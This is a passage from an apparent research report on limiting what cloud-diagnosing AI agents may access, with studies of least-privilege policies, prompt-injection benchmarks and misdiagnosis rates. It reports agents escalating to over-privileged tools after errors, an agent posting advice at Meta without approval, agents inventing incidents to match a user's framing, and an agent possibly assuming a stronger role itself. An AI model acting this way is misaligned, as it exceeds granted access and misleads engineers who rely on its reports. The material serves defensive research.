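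The model's instructions also cover when to avoid changes, but Classmethod treats them as a convenience and relies on AWS's permissions for security. An engineer can inspect those permissions completely, whereas AWS can change the guardrail on DevOps Agent without asking the customer. The company also avoids blocks on actions it considers safe and could, for instance, let the agent save Athena results in one bucket.

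However, this design has no vendor guardrail to block actions that an overly broad role allows. PowerUserAccess allows deletions, which AWS DevOps Agent will not perform, and its permissions apply for the whole session unless the company adds a session policy for each operation. The company would also have to build its own approval step if it wanted a person to check every change.

The separation between the two roles depends on who can switch between them. The server's own role can assume either one, so an agent with a command line on that server might request the more powerful role itself. The company could prevent this by making AWS require something only a person can supply, such as a one-time code from a phone.

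## Experiments on restricting what agents may do

Takayama's tests showed that AWS blocked particular requests, but they couldn't show how a limit changes an agent's results over many tasks. Controlled experiments can measure this by giving agents the same tasks with and without the limit. Most of these experiments study attacks rather than agents' own mistakes. Researchers hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection, and count how often the agent follows them.

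### Permissions that an agent borrows

A role broad enough for every task gives an agent more access than any one task needs, but a narrow role leads to frequent requests for approval, which people tend to grant. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The paper proposes giving an agent a few permanent permissions and letting it borrow others from a limited budget.

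The agent asks for a permission, such as reading one repository (a project's store of code), for a limited time. Software outside the model first checks whether the permission would complete a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, a session may not combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. If the request passes this check and the budget can support it, the agent pays for every minute it holds the permission:

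cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

The sum covers all borrowed permissions. A permission's power w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The surcharge h starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s is 1.5 if the session already has one element of the forbidden combination and 3 if it has two. The agent loses the permission when the time runs out, when it gives the permission back, or when the budget is empty.

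In the paper's example, an agent that has read untrusted text has to fix a program that won't build. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the public repository adds a way to send data out, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute. The agent reads first and holds write access for only six minutes, using 93 units in total. Holding both permissions for all 20 minutes would have used 240.

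These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. The paper reports no experiment with a real agent, so it offers no evidence that agents would save their budgets or complete their tasks. The scheme would also do little against a single bad read, because the budget limits only how much access an agent holds and for how long. An agent could still retrieve every customer's address in seconds.

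### Fixed rules under attack

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on SEAgent, a system that uses mandatory access control, which means that the agent can't waive the rules. Each agent, tool and database has fixed security labels. As the agent works, SEAgent records how information flows between them. It checks that flow against its rules, then allows the next call, blocks it or asks the user.

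Path rules could prevent some disclosures that ordinary permissions allow. For example, the checkout agent may need to read orders and write tickets. A path rule could allow both but stop the agent from writing a ticket after it has read orders.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two sets of tasks with built-in attacks, and no attack succeeded. In separate tests of ordinary work, SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from one another, had a task success rate up to 34% lower and a false alarm rate of up to 20% on tasks that needed several tools. How much restrictions interfere with ordinary work therefore depends heavily on how a system applies them.

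Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. A query that the checkout agent mistakenly sends to staging would fit this definition. But they assume that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to, so their results don't show how often SEAgent would catch such a query.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports a similarly clear result for Omega, a system for running agents on cloud servers. Privilege escalation attacks on agents with simulated tools succeeded 99.5% of the time without Omega's policies and never with them. The researchers knew the correct tool call for each task in advance and counted an attack as successful if the agent called a disallowed tool or passed unwanted arguments. The test therefore shows that Omega enforces its rules, but not that an engineer could write the right rules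 before an outage, when nobody knows which calls the agent will need.

### A new policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having a model write the policy after it receives the task. Suppose an engineer asks the checkout agent why checkout is slow. Before the agent starts, a model reads the request and the list of tools, then writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The rules might allow only searches of checkout's logs. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. If no rule allows a call, the code blocks it and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.

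The rules can change during the task. After each call, the model decides whether they might need an update, without seeing the call's result, which could contain an attacker's instructions. If it decides that they do, it reads the result and proposes new rules. A solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, then compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically when:

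A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The model can remove permissions freely, but it can add one only if a person approves or a preset rule allows it. If checkout's logs show connection timeouts, for example, the model might propose letting the agent read the orders database's settings. The solver would classify this as an expansion, and the agent would have to wait for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo's banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o model both ran the agent and wrote the policies.

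| How Progent handled the policy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| Kept the initial policy throughout | 2.5% |
| Accepted every change | 1.0% |
| Accepted reductions and refused expansions | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Had a person review the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

The initial policy accounts for most of the improvement. Only 6% of the proposed updates expanded the policy, so a reviewer would have had little to do. With Progent, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the agent started, let the agent complete fewer tasks and stopped fewer attacks because it couldn't allow a tool for some arguments and block it for others.

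On ASB, another set of attack tests, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

The AgentDojo results are limited evidence about read-only agents, because Shi and colleagues allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools in every task. Agents commonly need those tools to plan. The researchers mainly restricted actions like sending money or email, whereas the checkout agent does almost nothing but read. A policy that also restricted reading might block more of the checkout agent's tasks.

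### The dispute over fixed roles

The best argument for a fixed role is that people can know what it allows. An engineer can test it in advance and can establish months later what the agent could have accessed at a given time. With Progent, the agent's permissions might differ between two investigations of the same service and might change during either one, so an auditor would need a copy of every version of the policy. A fixed role also doesn't depend on how someone words a request during an outage.

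One argument for task-specific permissions is that agents do varied work. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has only the user's request. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs to write in one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires no write access. A fixed role that covers both requests would give the agent write access it doesn't need for the summary.

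Fixed roles also tend to be much broader than necessary. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also describe a common type of GitHub access token that lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. An agent needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues of one repository.

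Matching permissions closely to the task would be harder in an investigation than in the GitLab example, where the request names the object the agent needs. "Find out why checkout is slow" doesn't mention the orders database, though the agent might need to read it. Shi and colleagues attribute the success of Progent's initial policies partly to users stating their goals clearly, so those policies would probably do worse at diagnosis. The model could add permissions as it found evidence, but a person would have to approve each addition, or the company would have to accept additions automatically.

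A task may not even have a single narrowest set of permissions. The checkout agent, for example, could learn about the lowered connection limit from the orders database's settings or from a log of configuration changes. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on how someone weighs exposing the settings against exposing the change log. MiniScope, a 2025 permission system, works with OAuth scopes, the named permissions that many online services use. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope ranks scopes by which ones contain others, then uses an optimization program to choose among the remaining options by cost, without addressing whether the best choice is unique.

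The experiments don't settle the dispute, partly because they measure different things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. Besides blocked attacks, it recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, the burden on users, delays and whether audit records are preserved. The Progent study comes closest to a direct comparison. Its hand-written rules stopped every attack in the ASB benchmark, while model-written ones let 3.9% through. But the people who wrote the rules by hand used knowledge the model didn't have, such as which tools to trust.

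A company can use both approaches. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the tools for its current step, within a role that limits what it can ever do. Progent also supports permanent rules, and a model-written policy can't restore a call that those rules forbid. The shop could permanently exclude staging and payroll and let a model narrow the remaining access for each investigation. The fixed role would still limit the agent's access if the model's policy were too broad, but the agent could miss the fault if the policy were too narrow.

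### When a model writes the policy

The code that enforces a model-written policy is predictable, but the policy is a model's guess. Suppose an engineer reports that "the new checkout" is slow, and the model takes this to mean the copy in staging. It then writes a policy that allows searches in staging and blocks access to production.

If the model that writes the policy misreads the request, the agent might not notice, because it may well misread the request in the same way. In Progent's main tests, GPT-4o both wrote the policies and acted as the agent. Shi and colleagues also tried other models as policy writers and found attack success rates between 1% and 5%, so the choice of model matters. They didn't measure how often the policy writer and the agent make the same honest mistake, which would determine how well the policy protects against such mistakes.

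The solver can't correct a bad guess either. It can prove that a new policy allows more than the old one, but not that the additional access is justified. It would classify both permission to read the orders database's settings and permission to read every customer's address as expansions. A person has to decide whether each is justified, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve too much or describe the task ambiguously.

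*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before the agent reads any code or tool output, a model predicts which permissions the task will need. The software that runs the agent validates this prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task, which also limits the permissions of any helper agents. Hidden instructions in the code therefore can't influence the ceiling. But in an investigation, the model knows least about the fault at the start, so a ceiling set then is more likely to exclude something the agent needs.

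### Choosing a stronger tool without an attacker

Some experiments study agents that nobody is attacking. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test with 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it, but three have more privilege than necessary. For example, an agent that has to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The ordinary tools fail the first time with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The test records whether the agent switches to a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

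Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was often higher in the infrastructure category, which includes cloud services. In that category, it was 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 14.3% for GPT-5.2. The most relevant tasks for a read-only agent are the 99 in which the stronger tools access or expose more data than necessary. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose such a tool too early in 38.4% of those tasks, GPT-5.2 in 10.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.0%.

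Errors made the models more likely to choose excessive tools. GPT-5.2 chose one as its first move in only 5 tasks, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. An agent investigating an outage will meet many such errors, since the systems it queries may be failing.

General safety training didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It reduced one small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of excessive tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that specifically targeted least privilege worked better and reduced the rate of excessive tool use in another Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, from 64.9% to 27.0%.

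*FORTIS* (2026), a separate test of agents in ordinary use, identifies two habits behind such choices. When a request concerns several objects, models choose a tool that works across all of them instead of using a narrower tool several times. An agent asked about errors in checkout and two related services, for example, might search every log in the account. Models also choose a stronger tool for an optional feature that the weaker one lacks.

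In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the borrowing proposal, then tested whether agents choose better when they can see how much privilege each tool has. They gave eight models the ToolPrivBench tasks. In some runs, they instructed the model to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. In others, they ended each tool's description with a label that gave its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without ever using an over-privileged tool.

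| Model | Neither | Instruction | Labels | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8 | 24.4 | 14.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8 | 39.5 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9 | 68.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9 | 30.0 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

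Labels alone look better by Yang and colleagues' measure than they do here. The labels halved the rate at which Qwen3.5-397B switched to an excessive tool too early, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model mostly still used an excessive tool after each ordinary tool had failed once, even though all the ordinary tools would have worked on a second attempt.

The low figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 have a different cause. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. With neither the instruction nor the labels, it completed only 19.9% of tasks by any means. An engineer would probably prefer this to an agent that escalates, but would still have to do the unfinished tasks.

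After an error, Llama-3.1-8B often called a tool that didn't exist. Privilege labels, which were meant to make tool use safer, increased the number of tasks where this happened from 96 to 296, and the share of tasks the model completed fell from 82.0% to 45.2%. Labels about response times, which have nothing to do with privilege, also increased the invented calls, to 173.

Nothing in this experiment stopped an agent from using an excessive tool. Even with the instruction and the labels, Qwen3.5-397B used one in 39.3% of tasks. If its role had lacked the necessary permissions, the rate of successful use would have been zero. Parkinson and colleagues also conclude that labels complement enforcement and can't replace it. The experiment doesn't show how many tasks the agents would have completed under enforcement. They could have finished every task by retrying an ordinary tool, but the results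 for Claude suggest that some agents would have given up.

### From attacks to honest mistakes

A block works the same way whatever caused the request. If Progent's policy doesn't allow searches in staging, the code blocks them whether the agent is following an attacker's instructions or has mistaken staging for another environment. The attack experiments are therefore good evidence that software can enforce a limit on an agent that is trying to exceed it.

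Success rates against attacks don't carry over to honest mistakes. An attacker usually wants something that the task doesn't require, such as a payment to a stranger, so a policy that fits the task will tend to block it. Honest mistakes often stay close to the task. Suppose the checkout agent writes 100 wrong queries in a year, of which 10 go to staging and 90 search checkout's own production logs for the wrong field or the wrong hour. A role limited to production would block the 10 and allow the 90, even if it stopped every attack in a benchmark.

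Policies on arguments could catch some of the 90. If the agent uses a typed function such as count_errors, Progent could allow only calls for checkout with a start time after 13:00, which an AWS policy can't do. This would help when the agent picks the wrong hour. But if the policy writer confused Irish summer time with UTC, the rule could block the correct hour. Neither kind of policy would reliably catch an invented field in a free-form query.

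None of these studies isolates hallucinated queries under read-only cloud roles, and no other published experiment appears to do so. ToolPrivBench comes closest because it involves no attacker, but its tools are simulated and its agents choose between tools that all work. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to give the same model the same incidents under a broad and a narrow read-only role. They would then count the wrong queries each role blocked, the wrong queries it allowed and the useful queries it refused.

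## Experiments on wrong diagnoses by agents that only read

Even if AWS refused every query outside the checkout agent's role, the agent could still blame the wrong component. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often agents do this. Researchers took recordings of faults with known causes, or created faults in test systems, and asked agents to find the cause. In most of these tests, the agents worked from recorded data and couldn't change anything.

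### How often agents find the cause

Riddell and colleagues made the task fairly easy. Ordinary software searched the raw data for anomalies beforehand and turned them into alerts, so the models didn't have to write queries. The models also had a map of the system showing which services called each other and which servers they ran on. A company could run any of the six models on its own computers.

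The researchers tested each model in up to three setups. In one, the model called a tool, read the result and chose the next call. In another, it wrote a plan first and revised it along the way. In the third, which served as a baseline, the model received the alerts and the whole map at once and answered without tools. The researchers ran 48,000 simulated failures, which took 228 days of computing time.

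An answer was correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. The best model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, got its first answer right for 31% of faults in a system with 24 components, and for 3.5% in a system with 60. Random guesses would have been right about 2% and 0.1% of the time. Tools made little difference, as the same model scored 31% in the baseline and 29% when it chose its tool calls one by one.

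The larger system comes from OpenRCA, a public collection of 335 recorded failures in telecom, banking and online-shopping systems. OpenRCA also has its own agent, which writes and runs code to search the raw recordings. Kim, Park and colleagues ran that agent with five models in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (2026). The share of fully correct answers ranged from 3.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 12.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gopal and Krishnan ran the agent with the newer GPT-5.2 in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). Their results work out to 74 correct answers in 335 cases, or 22%.

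Agents did much better in *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers created 754 faults of 57 types in two Kubernetes systems, a small shop called OnlineBoutique and a larger ticketing service called TrainTicket. They recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned during each fault and replayed the same responses to every agent. On average across 11 models, the agents named the right component and fault type in 59% of the shop's cases and 49% of the ticketing service's.

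| Experiment | Test system | Best model tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Riddell and colleagues | 24 components | Qwen 3 (32B) | 31% |
| Riddell and colleagues | 60 components | Qwen 3 (32B) | 3.5% |
| Gopal and Krishnan | OpenRCA's raw recordings | GPT-5.2 | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | OnlineBoutique | GLM-5.1 | 78% |
| Wang and colleagues | TrainTicket | GPT-5 | 68% |

Results range from 3.5% to 78%, so a single misdiagnosis rate would mean little. OpenRCA's agent has to search a great deal of raw data and may have to give the time of the fault to within a minute. Wang and colleagues' agents had convenient tools and a list of the possible components and fault types. About half of the faults they were given were in categories that Wang and colleagues considered easy, often because an error message pointed towards the cause. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults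 and none of the hard ones, which slowed the system down without leaving an explicit clue.

The slow checkout would probably count as easy, because connection timeouts appear in the logs. The agent would still have to search the right field to find them.

None of these experiments included the strongest models available in autumn 2026. GPT-5.2 did better than older models with the same OpenRCA agent, so current models may well make fewer mistakes than the models in the table.

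### Misread data and early conclusions

To find out why so many answers were wrong, Kim and colleagues had a model check all 1,675 runs for a fixed list of failures, then verified its classifications themselves. A run could contain several failures.

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---:|
| Misread what the data meant | 71.2% |
| Skipped a relevant component or measurement | 63.9% |
| Mistook a symptom for the cause | 39.9% |
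| Relied on only one kind of data | 26.9% |
| Looked at the wrong period | 23.3% |
| Didn't check a finding against another source | 18.6% |

The 71.2% is much higher than Barke and colleagues' 33.3%, partly because Kim and colleagues recorded any misreading in a run, not just the first unrecovered error.

When agents looked at the wrong period, it was usually because they had confused time zones, as in the example of Irish summer time. Wrong queries also came from miscommunication within the agent. In OpenRCA's agent, a controller decides what to investigate and an executor writes the code, and the two exchange only summaries in ordinary language. In 18.8% of the steps analysed, the code didn't do what the controller had asked. The controller couldn't see the code, so it could easily mistake the answer to a different question for the answer to its own.

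The share of runs with misread data varied little between models, from 66.9% to 79.5%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent's design is the main bottleneck. That may be right, but all five models used the same design, so the comparison can't rule out a weakness the models share.

Riddell and colleagues looked for signs that an answer would be wrong. GPT-5 labelled the reasoning failures in 3,073 investigations, and two of the researchers reviewed 30 of them and largely agreed with its labels. Four of the 16 types of failure were the clearest predictors of a wrong diagnosis:

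- The model settled on one explanation early and neglected the alternatives.
- It repeated its plans or reasoning without making progress.
- It picked evidence without any systematic reason.
- It kept a claim after later evidence had contradicted it.

When one of these failures was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. The failure may not have caused the wrong answer, since a difficult fault could lead to both. It is also hard to tell from the labels how harmful invented evidence is, because each model had to offer three explanations and could invent evidence for one while being right about another.

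### Right answers on incomplete evidence

Wang and colleagues also checked whether agents had collected enough evidence for their answers. In one case, a Kubernetes service was supposed to forward requests to programs with two particular labels, but the programs had only one of them. The researchers defined complete evidence for this case as:

M1 ∧ [M4 ∨ (M2 ∧ M3)]

M1 is the observation that the service has no programs to forward requests to. M2 is the service's list of required labels, M3 is the programs' actual labels, and M4 is a configuration file that shows both. An agent therefore had to see the symptom (M1) and then confirm the mismatch, either by comparing M2 with M3 or by reading M4.

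GPT-5 gave the right answer without complete evidence in 33.1% of all cases on OnlineBoutique and 29.4% on TrainTicket. These cases made up nearly half of its correct answers. The researchers audited 100 such runs from three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to the faulty setting or component. In another 22, it had guessed between explanations without the evidence to tell them apart. In the other five, it had established the cause by a valid route that the researchers hadn't anticipated.

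In one run, the agent saw a service's response time rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and reported an artificial delay in the code. The code did contain an instruction to wait three seconds, but the agent never opened it.

An engineer could treat missing evidence as a warning. These percentages follow from Wang and colleagues' results:

| Model and system | Correct when evidence was complete | Correct when evidence was incomplete |
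|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 61% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 54% | 6% |

When GPT-5 answered without complete evidence, it was right about half the time. The smaller Qwen model often collected all the evidence it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion, so complete evidence is less reason to trust an answer when the model is weak.

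The researchers knew the true cause when they decided what counted as complete. An engineer handling an outage doesn't know the cause, but can still ask whether the agent has seen the faulty setting itself or only its effects. For example, if the checkout agent blames the orders database's connection limit, it should be able to show what the limit is set to.

### Missing data and narrow access

AWS warns that a narrow scope can hide root causes. Riddell and colleagues tested something close to this by removing all the alerts from one kind of data at a time (metrics, logs or traces) and repeating the investigations. Traces record the path each request takes through a system's services.

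| Data removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Metrics | Accuracy in locating the faulty component typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points |
| Logs | Accuracy in naming the type of fault fell by up to 13 points |
| Traces | Accuracy in naming both rose by up to 7 points |

Removing traces probably helped because they produced many noisy alerts that obscured rarer, more important ones. The models also focused on which services called each other and overlooked other connections, such as two programs sharing a server. Removing data can therefore improve a diagnosis if that data is mostly a distraction.

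A cloud role usually restricts access by component instead. If the orders database is at fault and the checkout agent's role leaves it out, the agent can't see the database's metrics, logs or settings, but can still see those of every other component. Riddell and colleagues didn't test this kind of restriction. It could well do more harm than removing one kind of data everywhere, because the agent might have no evidence that points to the database rather than to checkout. However, AWS would refuse a query about the database, which would at least be a sign that something was missing.

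Wider access wouldn't prevent most of the wrong answers on OpenRCA. Gopal and Krishnan found abnormal measurements for the faulty component in 69 of the 70 cases they examined. Their own agent received these measurements in a prepared table and still got only 12 of the 70 cases fully right. The measurements may not have been enough to identify the cause, because other components can look abnormal too and the model that audited the cases had been given the answer. Kim and colleagues also describe agents that looked only at processor use and never queried the available network measurements.

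It would make sense to follow AWS's advice and include everything checkout depends on in the checkout agent's scope, leaving out only unrelated services and noisy data. In a large company, the agent still won't be able to read some dependencies. Jarmak points out that in a very large codebase neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so the reviewer lacks the necessary evidence unless the software around the agent records it. The same applies to a large cloud system. With each diagnosis, the agent's software could list the dependencies that the agent didn't read or wasn't allowed to read.

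### General advice and knowledge of particular faults

Kim and colleagues tested whether two prompts could make Claude Sonnet 4 reason more carefully on 70 banking cases. One prompt required an explicit hypothesis for each type of measurement, and the other described the common failures and told the agent to avoid them. Neither meaningfully improved the diagnoses. With the first prompt, the agent considered data it had previously ignored, but it misread that data about as often as before. With the second, it acknowledged the descriptions of the failures and then made the same mistakes.

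A detailed procedure may make an agent's diagnoses worse. Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 five steps to follow, including grouping the anomalies by time and preferring the component where they began first. The agent solved 11 of 78 cases in one of OpenRCA's systems with this procedure and 22 without it. It solved 19 when they removed only the preference for the earliest anomaly. They suspect that many of the earliest anomalies were left over from a previous fault. The results come mostly from single runs, and the gain from removing the procedure wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

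Knowledge of particular faults helped more. Gopal and Krishnan had a model compare the agent's reasoning with the true causes of faults in one system, then write rules for recognizing each type of fault. They added the rules to the prompt for a second system with the same structure and types of fault. The number of solved cases rose from 11 to 28 out of 78, a statistically significant gain. Rules that a model wrote without studying any incidents raised the number only to 15.

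The rules are text in a prompt, and Kim and colleagues found that better prompts don't help. But the prompts in that study contained instructions on how to reason, while the rules describe what particular faults look like in this kind of system. The checkout shop could write similar rules from its own past incidents. For example, if traffic rises only after checkout has slowed down, the extra requests are probably customers clicking again.

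Examples of successful investigations don't always help agents diagnose new problems. When Wang and colleagues gave three models examples with similar symptoms, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on OnlineBoutique but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so an example may lead the agent to the wrong diagnosis.

### A precomputed model of the system

Instead of giving the agent rules, a company can have separate software work out how the system's components depend on each other and which faults would explain the current symptoms. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested software of this kind that their employer, Causely, sells.

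The experiment used a demonstration shop with 24 services and a deliberately introduced defect that made the payment service reject every transaction. Four agents each answered six questions about the faulty shop and three about the same shop without the defect. They answered each question once with Causely and once without, for a total of 72 runs.

| Outcome | Without Causely | With Causely |
|---|---:|---:|
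| Correct answers about the faulty shop | 21 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Invented problems in the healthy shop | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The company reports in its summary that accuracy in diagnosing root causes rose from 75% to 100% when there was a fault. Those figures combine the faulty and healthy shops, and reflect a rise from 9 to 12 correct answers out of 12. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the experiment had only one fault, few runs and no significance tests.

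Some agents reported problems that didn't exist. One tried to test the connection to checkout, but the test failed because kubectl, the command-line program it needed, wasn't available in its working folder. The agent concluded that checkout wasn't responding and described the effects on several other services. Another agent reported an incident when there was none, blaming real connection errors in checkout's logs on a real restart of a different service 74 minutes earlier.

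In two of the three questions about the healthy shop, the user reported a high rate of checkout errors, so the agents had to contradict the user to give the right answer. Without Causely, they also spent more time and text on the healthy shop than on the faulty one, apparently because they kept searching for a problem that matched the question.

Causely can report that it has found no active root cause, which gives the agent a reason to stop. It can also report the likely cause of a real fault, which the agent may only have to repeat. In Riddell and colleagues' experiment, the map showed how components were connected but not what had gone wrong, and accuracy remained low. This suggests that a map alone isn't enough and that much of Causely's benefit comes from its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis were wrong, for example because the fault was missing from Causely's library, the agent might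 repeat it without looking further. Dalal and colleagues didn't test such a case.

### Checks on a conclusion

Other remedies check the agent's claims before anyone acts on them. The simplest is to show the query and the raw result beside each claim. An engineer who read "checkout is not responding" next to an error about a missing program would probably see the mistake.

Kim and colleagues tested a similar idea between the two parts of OpenRCA's agent. They had the executor return its code and complete output along with its summary, and they gave the controller's full analysis to the executor. Communication failures fell in all four models tested, by up to 15 percentage points. The original data therefore helps a model detect results that don't answer its question, and it might help an engineer too. But the data wouldn't help if it were hard to interpret, and an engineer may not have time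 to read the results of 20 queries.

Software can also record the status of each query, as Song proposes, and mark refused or failed ones as "unknown" so that the agent can't count them as evidence. This would have stopped the agent from treating a missing program as a broken checkout. An empty result needs more care, because it sometimes points directly to the fault. Wang and colleagues found agents that ignored the absence of logs from a failed component or an empty list of programs behind a service, although both were important clues. The software should therefore distinguish at least three cases:

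| Result | Example | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or failed | AWS denies access to the orders database's settings | Nothing about the settings |
| Empty, query not verified | No lines where "severity" is "error" | Nothing until it has checked the field |
| Empty, query verified | No running programs behind the checkout service | The programs are missing |

These labels wouldn't catch every misleading result. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port (the number that identifies a program on a server). Because the connection did fail, the software would record the result as valid, and the agent could mistake its own error for a fault in the system.

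A second query can catch this if it relies on different information. Before reporting the failed connection, the agent could look up which port the service uses. If the checkout agent finds no errors in the logs, it could check the metrics for the number of failed requests. Repeating the log search would only produce the same empty result.

Asking a model to review its own answer seems to help less. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of organizing an investigation with GLM-5.1 on TrainTicket.

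| Method | Correct | Complete evidence | Text processed per case (thousands of tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary tool calls | 55% | 38% | 129 |
| The same, with a review of the answer | 57% | 36% | 231 |
| Codex, a coding agent | 67% | 81% | 205 |

Having the agent review its answer nearly doubled the amount of text but barely changed the results, even though the agent could investigate further after the review. Codex made more tool calls and collected complete evidence far more often, but a third of its diagnoses were wrong. An agent's interpretation of the evidence therefore still needs checking, even when it collects more of it.

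A different model could perform that check. In Riddell and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 labeled several kinds of poor reasoning that made a wrong answer more likely. A company could use such labels to decide which diagnoses an engineer should examine closely. The researchers used the labels only for analysis, so it isn't known how many wrong diagnoses this would catch or how many correct ones it would delay.

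### Engineers who receive a wrong diagnosis

None of these experiments tested whether an engineer given a wrong diagnosis would act on it. They measured how often agents are wrong, but the harm also depends on how often people believe a wrong diagnosis. If an agent is wrong in 32 of 100 incidents, as GPT-5 was in Wang and colleagues' tests, an engineer who accepts every diagnosis will act on 32 wrong ones, while one who catches three quarters of the errors will act on eight.

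Judging the evidence can be difficult even for experts. Gopal and Krishnan asked two engineers to decide whether the agent's errors came from poor reasoning or from data that didn't show the cause. The engineers knew the true cause of each fault, but their agreement was only 0.625 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An engineer handling an outage has less time and doesn't know the cause.

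An agent's readiness to answer is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Jarmak cites results from coding agents in which one model submitted finished work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them. Dalal and colleagues' experiment with a healthy shop also suggests that if an engineer already believes there is an incident and asks for its cause, the agent may invent one. The engineer may then take this as independent confirmation of the incident. A neutral question, such as whether checkout is working normally, would be less likely to have this effect.

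Jarmak also notes that a reviewer can seem ineffective because the interface hides the evidence they need to judge the request. An engineer asked to approve adding servers has little reason to doubt the agent's claim about a traffic surge if the approval screen shows nothing else. Adding the configuration change at 13:40 and the rise in traffic from 13:45 would let the engineer see that the change may have caused the rise. The agent's software would have to include recent changes automatically, because an agent that has overlooked the change won't mention it.

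## Incident reports and surveys

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta acted on an agent's wrong advice and exposed data to colleagues who weren't allowed to see it. The experiments on diagnosis didn't test whether engineers would act on such advice. In three other incidents that drew wide attention, an agent reportedly deleted something itself. Reports like these can show that a kind of harm occurs, and sometimes how, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar mistakes went unnoticed or unpublished.

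### Wrong advice at Meta

Mann first reported an incident at Meta in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, an article for the news site The Information that drew on internal communications and an incident report. An engineer had posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026), a second engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without approval. The first engineer followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers without authorization could see a large amount of company and user data. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

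Meta hasn't published the question or the answer, so outsiders don't know what the agent got wrong. The mistake led to the exposure through the engineer's permission to change who could see the data. Meta ended the exposure by revoking the unintended access. It says nobody mishandled user data, but it hasn't disclosed how much data was visible or to how many people.

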